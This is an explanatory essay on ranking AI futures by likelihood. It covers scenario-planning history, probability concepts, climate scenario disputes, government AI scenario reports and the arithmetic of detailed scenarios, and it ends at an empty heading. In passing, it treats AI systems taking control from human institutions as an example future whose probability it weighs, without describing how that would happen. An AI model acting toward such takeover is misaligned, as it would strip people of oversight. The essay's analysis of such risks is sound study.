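# Ranking AI futures by likelihood: what scenario probabilities mean and how far they can be trusted

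## Scenarios, forecasts and likelihood tiers

Ranking futures by likelihood means describing several ways the future could go and sorting them by how probable they seem. Military planners, intelligence analysts and climate researchers have all tried versions of this. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) do it constantly, more often in words than in numbers. They might call one development near-certain, another likely, and others plausible or speculative. Each of these categories is a likelihood tier. The list below is an invented example, so its placements are not findings.

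| Tier | Future |
|---|---|
| Near-certain | AI does more economically useful work in 2030 than in 2026 |
| Likely | Progress in AI up to 2030 keeps roughly its present pace |
| Plausible | AI systems carry out most AI research by 2030 |
| Speculative | AI systems take control from human institutions by 2040 |

### The vocabulary

A *scenario* is a description of one way the future could go, usually with several linked events. In one example, an AI developer hands its research over to its own systems in 2028, its lead over rivals widens, and its government takes the firm over. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) gathered 77 published definitions of the word, mostly from one school of business planning, and found more agreement than they had expected from the field's complaints about confusion. By the shared definition, scenarios are stories about the future and forces outside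 the planner's control. They should be possible and internally consistent, and they come in sets whose members differ in meaningful ways.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future with a stated or implied probability, definite enough to check later, such as "there is a 30% chance that a government takes over a leading AI developer before 2030". The scenario also includes this takeover, but there the writer claims only that it could happen. Checking a forecast requires *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event occurred. These are harder to write than they look. For the near-certain entry in the table, one rule might compare AI firms' inflation-adjusted revenue in 2026 and 2030. But if prices fell faster than use grew, revenue would drop even as the amount of useful work rose.

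The probability in a forecast usually expresses someone's *credence*, or degree of belief in a claim. Someone who is equally willing to bet on rain tomorrow and on drawing a red ball from an urn with 70 red balls in 100 has a credence of 70% in rain. *Calibration* is agreement between credences and how often the claims come true. If a forecaster gives 80% to each of fifty claims and forty come true, she is well calibrated at that level. A single claim can't show whether she is. A common starting point for a credence is a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome has occurred in a class of similar past cases (the *reference class*). If nine of the last thirty new rocket models failed on their first flight, the base rate of failure is 30% and the reference class is first flights of new rocket models.

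A future is *plausible* if it is coherent and fits what people know. Unlike probability, plausibility has no number attached. It is plausible that an AI-written novel will win a major prize in 2028, and also plausible that none will, but the probabilities of those two outcomes must sum to 100%. The two outcomes form a *partition*, a set of futures of which exactly one must occur. The table's entries are not a partition, because the first three could all come true. A person could therefore give the four entries probabilities of 97%, 60%, 15% and 5%, which total 177%, without contradicting herself.

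### From Kahn to Shell

Scenarios were first used for purposes other than forecasting. In the late 1940s, according to the management magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US military, started telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) dates the planning tool itself to the 1950s, when Kahn laid out alternative paths to nuclear war and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could end very differently. The word came from the theatre, where a scenario was a plot outline with staging instructions. Kahn reportedly liked it because it emphasised creating a story more than forecasting.

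Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, and the institute's *The Use of Scenarios* explains what scenarios are for. They force analysts to deal with details and dynamics that they could avoid in an abstract discussion, and they serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce, as with nuclear war. The text also says that scenarios are not predictive devices, and it cautions against considering only the most plausible or probable situations.

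The corporate planners Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell took the method into business. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history drawn from Shell's scenario archive, begins with an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967, in which Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part. The exercise produced two scenarios running to the year 2000: one of free trade and steady growth, which Shell named the "Belle Epoque", and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism, state direction and constraints on oil supply.

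Shell used to plan with a system that forecast six years ahead. It tried scenarios experimentally in 1971 and recommended them throughout the group in 1973. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) explained why the company gave up the forecasting system. He argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are often reasonably accurate, yet they rest on the assumption that tomorrow will resemble today, so they fail in exactly the years when conditions shift. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast from five prominent forecasters was that US output would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

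Wack's team first presented four futures for oil: a surprise-free one, one in which producer governments tripled their tax take, one with slow economic growth, and one in which coal and nuclear energy displaced oil. The results were poor, because top managers found the scenarios reasonable but could not use them. Wack concluded that the planners had to separate real uncertainties from "predetermined elements", events that have already occurred but whose consequences have yet to unfold. For example, anyone who knows that heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper Ganges can say with little doubt that something extraordinary will happen at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares several days later. The near-certain entry in the table is partly similar, because the AI systems that already do useful work in 2026 will not vanish by 2030, but economies are much less well understood than rivers.

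Shell's reputation for foresight deserves some caution. The *Harvard Business Review* introduced Wack's article by claiming that scenarios had prepared Shell's management for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* treats the later celebration of this success as mythmaking, and argues that Shell also used scenarios to promote futures in which oil companies prospered and to influence governments. Scenario writers may have a stake in which future their audience expects. Prediction was also not the stated purpose, and Harvard Business Review (2013) later wrote that planning in Shell's style "has never really been about predicting the future". Kahn and Wack attached no probabilities to their scenarios, but Wilson's team at General Electric did, and practitioners have argued ever since about whether to include them.

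### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

Futures researchers sort futures into classes that resemble likelihood tiers but are not all defined by likelihood. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) traces the scheme to a 1978 taxonomy by Henchey with four classes. Possible futures might happen, perhaps with the help of knowledge that nobody has yet; Voros gives warp drive as an example. Plausible futures could happen on our present understanding of physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are likely to happen, usually because current trends lead there. Preferable futures are those that somebody thinks ought to happen. Later writers drew the scheme as a cone that widens from the present, and Voros added an outer class, "preposterous", for futures that people dismiss as ridiculous, and a single "projected" future that continues business as usual.

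In the futures cone, every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible, while a preferable future can sit anywhere in the cone. The bands in a tiered list are mutually exclusive, so calling the automation of AI research "plausible" there means that it is not "likely". A reader who learned the word from the futures cone would think the automation could still be likely.

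A second mismatch is that Voros's possible and plausible classes differ in the knowledge a future would require, and neither has a percentage attached. A future that needs no new science can still be very improbable if it needs a great many people to behave unusually.

### Probability, evidence and strangeness

A person who labels a future "speculative" may mean that it is improbable, that the evidence about it is thin, or simply that it sounds outlandish. Any one of these can easily be true without the others.

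Two people can give the same probability based on different amounts of evidence, and new information should then move them by different amounts. For example, one person has tested a coin at length and found it fair, while another has never seen the coin and regards every possible bias as equally likely. Both give heads a 50% chance. If the coin then comes up heads eight times in ten tosses, the first person should stay at about 50%, since a fair coin occasionally does this. The second should move to 75% for the next toss, which is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), the standard result for that starting assumption. Someone who gives 15% to the automation of most AI research by 2030 could be in either position, and readers can't tell which from the label "plausible".

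In the most uncertain cases, even the list of possible outcomes is in doubt. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* contrasts fair dice and horse races, where an observer can work out or intuit credible odds, with *terra incognita*, where the observer may not know how many dice are in play or what counts as winning. Subjective probabilities there may describe little beyond the beliefs of those who hold them. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) takes a similar view of expert surveys about AI, which record the beliefs prevalent now and whose estimates could all be flawed in the same way. Such numbers may still have value, but a 5% from a survey is a different kind of estimate from a 5% based on a long record of similar cases.

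How strange a future seems depends on the audience. Voros's standard case is the Apollo 11 Moon landing, which passed through most of his classes, from preposterous to the past. The Hudson Institute text similarly says that many sequences of events in history seem plausible now only because they happened. For AI, the sense of what is strange comes partly from fiction, so a future that resembles a film may sound silly or oddly familiar. Avin notes that films and novels have to entertain and tend to give AI a robot's body, which has no bearing on how probable a loss of human control is.

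Ordinary-sounding futures can also mislead. "Progress keeps roughly its present pace" is the least dramatic line in the table after the first, but it requires that nothing important speeds up or slows down for four years. Wack kept a surprise-free scenario in Shell's package because managers would recognise their own outlook in it, though he observed that such scenarios rarely happen.

### Order and size

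Even if tiers are based on probability alone, a ranking can be ordinal, with future A listed as more likely than future B, or numerical, with A at 60% and B at 5%. People can often agree on an order when they can't agree on numbers, but the order doesn't show how likely each future is or how far apart the probabilities are.

| | A | B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60% | 5% | A above B |
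| Second forecaster | 60% | 55% | A above B |
| Third forecaster | 6% | 5% | A above B |

The three forecasters rank the scenarios in the same order, but the second thinks B is more likely than not, while the third expects neither A nor B. Tier labels restore some of the information about likelihood that a ranking leaves out, because "near-certain" is more informative than "top of the list", but how much they restore depends on how readers interpret them.

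The gap matters most at the bottom of a ranking. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would fully prevent a loss of 50. For someone who cares only about the average result, it is worth buying whenever the probability of the loss exceeds 2%. At 5% the precaution is worth 2.5 units, and at 0.5% it is worth 0.25. The least likely of four scenarios could have either probability, so its rank alone doesn't show whether to buy the precaution.

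Different deadlines complicate the comparison between the table's speculative entry and the one above it. The speculative entry, loss of control, covers the fourteen years to 2040, while the other covers only the four years to 2030. Allowing more time can't make an event less likely, so the same loss of control by 2030 would rank the same or lower.

### *60+ Possible Futures*

*60+ Possible Futures*, a list on an online forum, asks readers how much "probability mass" they put on each of its scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. Four of its eight categories cover worlds without AGI, because humanity prevents it, goes extinct some other way, takes a different path, or meets some stranger obstacle. In the other four, AGI arrives and people die, live on fairly normally, become very different humans, or see the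 universe optimised. New entries should not substantially overlap with existing ones, and the compiler must judge them at least 0.01% probable.

Splitting 100% across a list requires scenarios that don't overlap and together cover every possibility, and this list doesn't quite meet that requirement. In "Slow take-off AI", AGI develops gradually over decades or centuries. In "Human retirement", it takes over all existing economic tasks and people share the proceeds. Both could happen. One commenter expected a hybrid of several entries rather than any single one. Most entries also lack dates and resolution criteria, and nobody can confirm in any given year that humanity will never build AGI.

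The way the list divides up the future can also affect the probabilities a reader assigns. It has 73 entries, 22 without AGI and 51 with it. A reader with no strong views who gave each entry the same probability would end up with about a 70% chance of AGI, and an 11% chance that AGI arrives and humanity dies, because eight entries describe that outcome. If the compiler had added eight more entries describing it, the 11% would rise to nearly 20% without any new evidence. It is safer to split the 100% between AGI and no AGI before looking at the entries, and then divide each part among its entries.

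The compiler also invites readers to use the list to choose which futures they want to make more likely. In Voros's terms, that choice concerns preferable futures, and someone filling in the probabilities has to keep it separate from the question of how likely each future is.

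## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities at all

*60+ Possible Futures* asks readers to spread probability over a list of scenarios, which many professional scenario writers would refuse to do. For decades, the planners at Shell, the research institute SRI International and the consultancy Global Business Network opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios. The main official AI scenario reports of 2026 leave them out too. But anyone who acts on a set of scenarios has to take some more seriously than others, and critics of leaving probabilities out think this amounts to using them without admitting it.

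### The case against

Giving probabilities to several futures at once requires a list of outcomes that don't overlap and together cover every possibility. A race card provides such a list for a horse race, but nobody has one for the next twenty years of AI. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem affects subjective probabilities as much as those based on past frequencies. Both require listing all the possibilities in advance, and people draw up such lists from what they already know. Surprises come from what they don't know, including things they are unaware of not knowing. A low probability for an extreme outcome may therefore reflect limited knowledge, and planners who dismiss the outcome because of that number leave themselves more open to surprise.

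The requirement for a complete list of outcomes is easier to meet than it seems. For a single well-defined event, "it happens" and "it doesn't" are a complete list, so a forecaster can give 10% to a government takeover of a leading AI developer before 2030 without foreseeing every possible course of AI policy. A longer list can end with an "other" entry, as two risk analysts proposed in 1981. Derbyshire and colleagues reply that such an entry allows for unknown outcomes without preparing anyone for them. That is a fair reason to keep looking for possibilities, but it doesn't make the probabilities incoherent.

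The objection is stronger against whole scenarios. The alternatives to a scenario include futures that differ from it in one trivial detail as well as futures that look nothing like it, so the scenario's probability depends heavily on how much of its detail has to come true.

In the mid-twentieth century, the economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed a replacement for probability that doesn't require a complete list of possible outcomes. It measures how surprised a person would be if an outcome occurred. An outcome has a "potential surprise" of zero if she sees no obstacle to it, and the maximum if she thinks it impossible. The values don't have to add up to a fixed total. A planner might give zero both to AI progress slowing and to it continuing. If she later thinks of a war that halts chip production, she can give that zero too without changing the other two values. With probabilities, she would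 have to lower at least one of the others to make room for the war. The potential surprise of "A or B" is the lower of the two values, whereas the probabilities of two mutually exclusive outcomes are added together.

Shackle's measure of potential surprise suits an open list of futures, but it can't rank those near the top. Ten futures may all have zero potential surprise even if one is far more likely than the rest. The measure is better at separating mildly surprising futures from astonishing ones, which would help with the bottom of a tiered list.

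Scenario planners in the Shell tradition also argue that numbers narrow people's attention. Wack reportedly called probability analysis "an enemy to thinking". Millett collected the practitioners' reasons for objecting to probabilities. Once one scenario has the highest probability, managers treat it as the forecast and neglect the others, although the least likely scenario sometimes holds the largest threat or opportunity. Numbers also suggest more precision than the judgement behind them has. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely agree on its probability, so asking for one damages the cohesion that the exercise should build.

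These practitioners wanted managers to consider all the scenarios equally likely. But that is itself a probability judgement, and as with *60+ Possible Futures*, it depends on how the list divides up the future. The practitioners needed to tell managers to prepare for every scenario, which managers can do without assuming the scenarios are equally likely.

### The case for

Millett answers that people don't treat scenarios equally even when told to. Teams and executives favour the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishes. Asking for probabilities forces them to look at likely futures that they would rather dismiss. It also makes them explain their judgements, so colleagues can see and dispute their assumptions. A team can also revise a stated probability when news arrives, but it may not notice that an unstated one is out of date.

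The argument for giving probabilities is stronger when a decision is due. Suppose a ministry can spend money on retraining office workers or protecting hospitals against cyberattacks, and its scenarios include one future where retraining is the greater need and another where hospital security is. Splitting the money evenly is the best choice only under certain beliefs about how likely the two futures are, how bad each would be and how much the money would help, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the ministry declines to discuss likelihood, its officials still have those beliefs, but nobody checks them.

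This shows that some choices imply probabilities, but not that those probabilities are any good. A planner can also sometimes avoid the question. If the ministry finds a measure that works tolerably well in both futures, such as training more hospital IT staff, it may not need to know which is more likely. Defenders of the Shell approach can fairly say that it is designed to find such measures. The method helps less when every option is good in one future and useless in another.

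Millett worked for years with a method that uses probabilities from the start. Analysts at the Battelle research institute divided a question into as many as 24 trends or issues and gave each two to four possible states in the target year. Every state received a starting probability. Experts then estimated, in a matrix, how each state would affect the chances of every other. In an invented example, cheap electricity might start at 40%, and a boom in data centres might reduce its chances. A program used the matrix to push each state's probability up to 1 or down to 0, and sorted the resulting combinations by how often they occurred. Even with two states each, 24 issues produce 2²⁴ combinations, or about 16.8 million, too many for experts to rate one at a time.

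The resulting frequencies follow from the experts' own judgements. The exercise can show an expert that her views conflict, but it can't add to what she knows. The evidence that it helps is also limited. Millett, who managed the reprogramming of Battelle's software and later ran a consultancy that used the method, relies on his experience of more than 100 projects, with no comparison group.

He says scenarios should have probabilities provided there is enough time and money, the team is comfortable with Bayesian probabilities (credences that people revise as evidence arrives), and the managers and the company's culture value numbers. These conditions all describe the client and don't cover whether anybody's probabilities on the subject would be informative, which is most of the dispute about AI in 2040.

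### Ranking without numbers

Some writers on scenario methods argue that a team doesn't have to choose between plausibility and probability, since it can combine them in several ways. It might write plausible scenarios first and then ask which seem more likely. It might start from a forecast and write scenarios in which the forecast fails. Or it might assign probabilities to individual events within the scenarios, but not to the scenarios as a whole.

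How far a team can go depends on what it knows. The policy analysts Warren Walker and Jan Kwakkel, with colleagues, have sorted uncertainty into levels by what an analyst can do with the possible futures:

| Level of uncertainty | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|
| Shallow | List the futures and give each a probability |
| Medium | List the futures and rank them by likelihood, without saying how much likelier one is than another |
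| Deep | List the futures, but not rank them |
| Recognised ignorance | Admit that surprises are possible, without being able to list the futures |

Other writers use *deep uncertainty* more broadly, for any situation where the parties don't know, or can't agree on, the probabilities or even the list of outcomes.

A likelihood ranking without numbers belongs at the medium level, and the objection that we lack a complete list of possible futures hardly affects it. A person can judge a slowdown in AI progress more likely than a complete halt by considering only those two futures, and discovering another possibility wouldn't change their order. But a ranking alone isn't enough to decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

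The levels also apply to individual questions more than to whole subjects. Next year's revenue at the large AI firms probably involves fairly shallow uncertainty, while the form of government in a world with AI far more capable than any person belongs near the bottom of the table. A scenario report that covers both questions can't sensibly treat them the same way.

### Does "plausible" stretch people's thinking?

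Planners who avoid the word "probable" usually ask for "plausible" extremes instead. In the most common workshop method, participants diagram the forces behind an outcome, then name its two most extreme but still plausible values. Users of the method assume that asking for "plausible" values takes them further from the present than asking for "probable" ones would. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this assumption with 264 people recruited online, all with a degree or equivalent qualification.

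Each participant considered how many people would die of COVID-19 in England in February 2022 and what the median UK house price would be in August 2022. They saw the figures for August 2021 (2,989 deaths and £264,244) and diagrams of forces that could push each figure up or down. Then they gave one high and one low value for each question. The researchers asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" ones and a third for "probable" ones. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one question and a complex diagram for the other. The table gives the average distance between the high and low values.

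| Word in the question | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Deaths, simple diagram | Deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

The word "surprising" roughly doubled the range for house prices, but the result for deaths is less reliable. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. The huge figure for the simple diagram has a standard deviation of 124,269, so a few very large answers must account for much of it. The reported p-value for "surprising" against "plausible" deaths is 0.030, which fits a one-tailed test (one that looks for a difference only in the predicted direction). A two-tailed test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

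Derbyshire and colleagues report in their summary that "plausible" and "probable" values did not differ significantly. Their results show no significant difference for deaths, but for house prices the range was wider for "plausible" than for "probable" (p = 0.039, again apparently one-tailed). The two words seem to have similar effects, but the experiment doesn't establish that people think they mean the same thing. A questionnaire at the end also suggests that the two ideas are close, since participants clearly distinguished surprise from both, but some distinguished plausibility from probability less well.

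That counts against the Shell tradition, because asking for plausible futures may not stretch people's thinking much. It is weaker evidence against using numbers, since no participant had to give a probability. Someone asked for a house price with only a 1% chance of being exceeded might also have gone well beyond the usual range. A wide range also isn't evidence of accuracy, since a range from zero to infinity would always contain the actual price. And the participants worked alone for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario exercises involve people who know the subject and can take several days of group discussion.

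The finding also matters for people who only read scenarios. If "plausible" and "probable" mean much the same to them, a warning that a scenario is merely plausible won't stop them from treating it as a forecast.

### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have tried publishing scenarios without saying how likely they are. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, none with a probability. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers couldn't judge how much to worry about the high end without some idea of its likelihood, and that if the experts didn't supply one, other people would make up their own.

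Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probability means something different in the natural sciences, where researchers can repeat measurements. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, which influence one another and involve choices that nobody has made yet. They feared that assigning probabilities to emissions paths would replace an admission of uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

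Schneider's prediction about users later proved correct. Around 2011, climate modellers adopted a new set of four pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches by 2100. Its creators presented it as a high-emissions path in a world without climate policy. Many studies of climate impacts then called it "business as usual". That phrase works as a likelihood label, because it suggests what will happen if nobody does anything new.

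In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, also in *Nature*, asked colleagues to stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. The pathway required about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and they thought existing policies would lead to roughly 3°C of warming, well below what RCP8.5 implies. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had stayed within 1% of the pathway, so they considered it useful for planning up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended on land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already below the pathway.

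Other defenders of RCP8.5 argued that warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than the models include, so high concentrations might follow from lower human emissions. Strong warming in a model also makes its effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. These are good reasons to keep studying a high scenario, but they don't make its emissions likely. Much of the dispute came from people defending one use of RCP8.5 against criticism of another.

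In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, without giving a number. The designers of the scenarios for the next round of climate model comparisons go further and consider emissions at the old high end implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and the recent course of emissions. Their new high scenario has lower emissions. They still don't assign probabilities, but "implausible" here is in effect a probability judgement, because cheap solar panels make a coal boom much less likely while leaving it coherent and possible.

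Experience since then supports Schneider more than his critics, although it doesn't show that numbers would have prevented the misuse of RCP8.5. It was known from the beginning that RCP8.5 was a high-end case, but many users left that out. A rough likelihood helps only if people who reuse the scenario include the likelihood too.

### AI scenarios without likelihoods

Governments that commission AI scenarios have mostly followed Grübler and Nakicenovic in not giving them probabilities. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) explicitly excludes estimates of likelihood. It offers five scenarios. Progress in AI slows in two of them ("Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier"), continues in two ("Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy") and speeds up sharply in one ("Take-Off"). They are not mutually exclusive, since the real future could mix elements of several or pass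 from one to another. They also leave out any action by the UK government, which is supposed to use them to decide what to do.

Under those terms, probabilities for the five scenarios wouldn't have to sum to 100%, and each would apply only if the government did nothing. The three groups come closer to covering every outcome without overlapping. If the boundaries between slow, continued and accelerated progress were firm, a forecaster could give each group a probability. Some expert surveys ask for probabilities of broad AI scenarios like these.

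The number of scenarios in each group does not show how likely that group is. For its first set, in 2023, the Government Office for Science took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It removed the implausible or incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The office used broadly the same approach in 2026, with six uncertainties. Voting for diversity favours scenarios that differ from one another, regardless of how likely they are. A reader who gave each of the five equal weight would assign 40% to slower progress, 40% to continued progress and 20% to take-off, only because the first two groups contain two scenarios each and the third contains one.

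The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios in its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, completed in April 2025. It decided against doing so because it wanted policymakers to appreciate each possibility and the decisions that could lead there. To develop the scenarios, CFG began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold. These give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, from which CFG discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

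CFG excluded two kinds of future for very different reasons. It excluded an AI arms race without automated AI research because it thought this unrealistic. It excluded powerful, freely downloadable models without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more for policy, "not because it is unlikely". Each exclusion depends on two of the nine answers, so it removes a quarter (128) of the 512 combinations. Someone who looks only at the finished scenarios can't tell that CFG thought only the first kind of future unrealistic, and might well conclude that downloadable models usually lead to large-scale misuse.

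Estimates of likelihood also re-enter a scenario through the numbers it uses. For its Take-off scenario, CFG needed a 2025 score on a test of AI research skills, where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. It used 1.21, the median prediction on the forecasting platform Metaculus. So on that measure, for that year, the fastest scenario in the set assumed no faster progress than the median forecast.

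*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper, describes four classes of future, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities and doesn't claim that they cover everything, since progress could, for example, continue until 2027 and then stop. It calls all four plausible because the evidence is insufficient to rule any of them out, a standard that a future with a 2% chance might meet as easily as one with a 50% chance. The paper describes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as "speculative" variants of accelerating progress and concludes that they are plausible too, whereas a tiered list would have to put each of them in one category or the other.

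Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, and when they asked what level of AI performance the experts expected in 2030, the answers matched the "slows" and "continues" classes. These answers are compatible with ranking those two classes as more likely than the others, but they don't establish that ranking, because a person who gives 25% to each of the four classes would probably also name a middle level when asked what they expect.

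The Government Office for Science makes likelihood judgements more openly in its key findings. For example, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated, whereas in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at that level. The office therefore considers a central feature of that scenario less likely than a concentrated market, and policymakers could use that judgement if it appeared beside the scenario.

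### Predetermined elements

The Government Office for Science also states that AI capabilities "will continue to increase". This kind of claim belongs in the near-certain tier, and it holds in all five scenarios. But one of the four classes in Hobbs and colleagues is a future where the best systems stay roughly as capable as they were in late 2025.

All five of the UK office's scenarios include further AI progress, partly because of how the office built its scale. It scores capability in 2030 from 1 to 5, and even a 1 means systems substantially more capable than today's. The office may well be right that progress will continue, but the fact that all five scenarios include it is not evidence for that, because the scale has no score for a future without progress.

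The dates also explain some of the difference. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, while the Government Office for Science published in June 2026 and cites evidence from that February. Any improvement between those dates is evidence against a plateau at the 2025 level. It is much weaker evidence against a plateau that begins later, at a higher level, which the UK scenarios don't include.

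Even if a claim holds in every chosen scenario, its probability depends on how likely those scenarios are to include the real future. Suppose the scenarios, taken broadly, have an 80% chance of including it, and the claim has a 50% chance of holding if they don't. The claim's probability is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%. If the scenarios have only a 30% chance of including the real future, the claim's probability falls to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%. Without an estimate for futures outside the set, the claim is only guaranteed to be at least as likely as the scenarios combined, and authors who decline to discuss likelihood can't say how likely that is.

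Wack's "predetermined elements" had to pass a different test. He could be confident about the flood at Rishikesh because the rain had already fallen upstream, and he would have been equally confident if he had never written a scenario. For AI, the test is what has already happened and whether its consequences can still be stopped. The further spread of existing systems passes fairly well, because the systems already exist and many organisations have yet to use them fully. The Government Office for Science notes that even after a slowdown, developers could find new ways to build AI into products, and existing capabilities also continue to spread in the stalled future of Hobbs and colleagues. This spread is only near-certain, because a war, a severe regulatory backlash or a run of accidents could still interrupt it.

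Continued improvement at the frontier of AI depends on developers finding more money, electricity, chips and ideas, and the ideas in particular have not been found yet. There are strong reasons to expect more progress, but they support a high probability rather than certainty, and anyone who predicts further progress should defend the prediction as a probability.

### Using forecasts to structure scenarios

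Forecasts can also help planners choose scenarios, even when nobody trusts the exact numbers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, recommends this use to US policymakers. It argues that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable one is. They look for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and lack adequate preparation. If some experts forecast human-level AI within a few years, the government would then have a reason to plan for that case without settling on a date.

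The report should be read with some care because large language models drafted most of it. Sarma and colleagues say they corrected invented citations and factual errors before publication, but at least one inconsistency remains. In the summary, "high-level machine intelligence" means machines that outperform humans at every task, but later it means systems that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much easier to achieve. A forecast date for one doesn't apply to the other, so it is better to take the survey figures from the original surveys. The advice on planning doesn't depend on those figures and can be judged on its reasoning.

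This reasoning is sensible but incomplete. "Plausible" is again a threshold, and far more scenarios would pass it than a government has staff to plan for. Choosing among them requires at least a rough judgment of how harmful and how likely each one is. Sarma and colleagues give part of an answer by asking for conditional forecasts, such as how the expected arrival of some capability would change under a different investment policy. An official can use these to see what her decision might change, which she can't do with an unconditional probability such as 20%.

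They also propose triggers for revisiting plans, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without human help, or automating more than half of AI research. Events like these could occur in several scenarios. Each event could have its own probability if it had a date and resolution criteria, even if the planners never agree on a probability for any scenario.

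## How much probability a detailed future can carry

A scenario made of several events can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Each extra event lowers the scenario's probability or leaves it unchanged. People in experiments often judge otherwise, because added detail can make a story more convincing.

### Adding steps

The probability of B given A is the share of futures with A in which B also happens. In symbols, P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). To add a third event, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the same rule again:

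P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose AI systems carry out most AI research by 2030 in 150 of 1,000 equally likely futures. In 90 of those 150, the leading developer pulls further ahead of its rivals, and in 9 of those 90, its government takes it over. All three happen in 9 of the 1,000 futures, or 0.9%. The chain rule gives the same result by multiplying the probability of each event given the earlier ones (15% × 60% × 10%).

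A scenario's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening given that the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. It probably won't happen, even though each step is very likely. At 97% per step, the probability is about 74%. If the 90% figures ignore the other steps, the probability that all ten happen could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the steps always happen or fail together, and 0% if each step fails in a different tenth of futures, because then one of them always fails.

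Even the most likely detailed story can be improbable. Imagine ten yes-or-no questions about AI, each with a 60% chance of "yes" whatever the other answers are. "Yes" to all ten is the most likely of the 1,024 combinations, but its probability is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A writer who picks the more likely answer every time makes the best single guess, but still has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one detail wrong.

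A likelihood tier therefore has to apply either to a broad class of futures or to one specific story, not both. In the example with 1,000 futures, the automation of most AI research has a 15% chance and might count as plausible, while the three-event story has a 0.9% chance and belongs at the bottom of a list. If a writer uses the story to illustrate the class and gives both the same label, some readers will think the whole story is as likely as the automation. Others will find the government takeover far-fetched and dismiss the automation too, although 141 of the 150 futures with automation don't follow that story.

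### Adding routes

An outcome that can come about in several ways gains probability from each of them. Suppose five independent routes lead to the same outcome and each has a 10% chance. The chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the outcome has about a 41% chance even though each route is unlikely. Adding the five figures would give 50%, which is correct only if no two routes can both happen.

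The routes may also share a cause. Suppose all five depend on a technical breakthrough with a 20% chance, and each has an independent 50% chance once the breakthrough occurs. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the outcome's probability is now 20% × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. A shared cause like this lowers the chance that at least one route happens and raises the chance that all of them do.

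Near-certain claims tend to be broad or able to come true in many ways. An example is the claim that AI will do more useful work in 2030 than in 2026. It doesn't specify a firm, country or technique, and better systems, lower prices or greater use of existing systems could each be enough to make it true.

Alarming outcomes can also be broad, in that they could come about in many different ways. A person can give less than 1% to every story she has read about AI systems taking control from human institutions and still give 10% to the outcome itself without contradicting herself. Showing that one of many such stories is far-fetched barely changes the total.

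### Carlsmith's six premises

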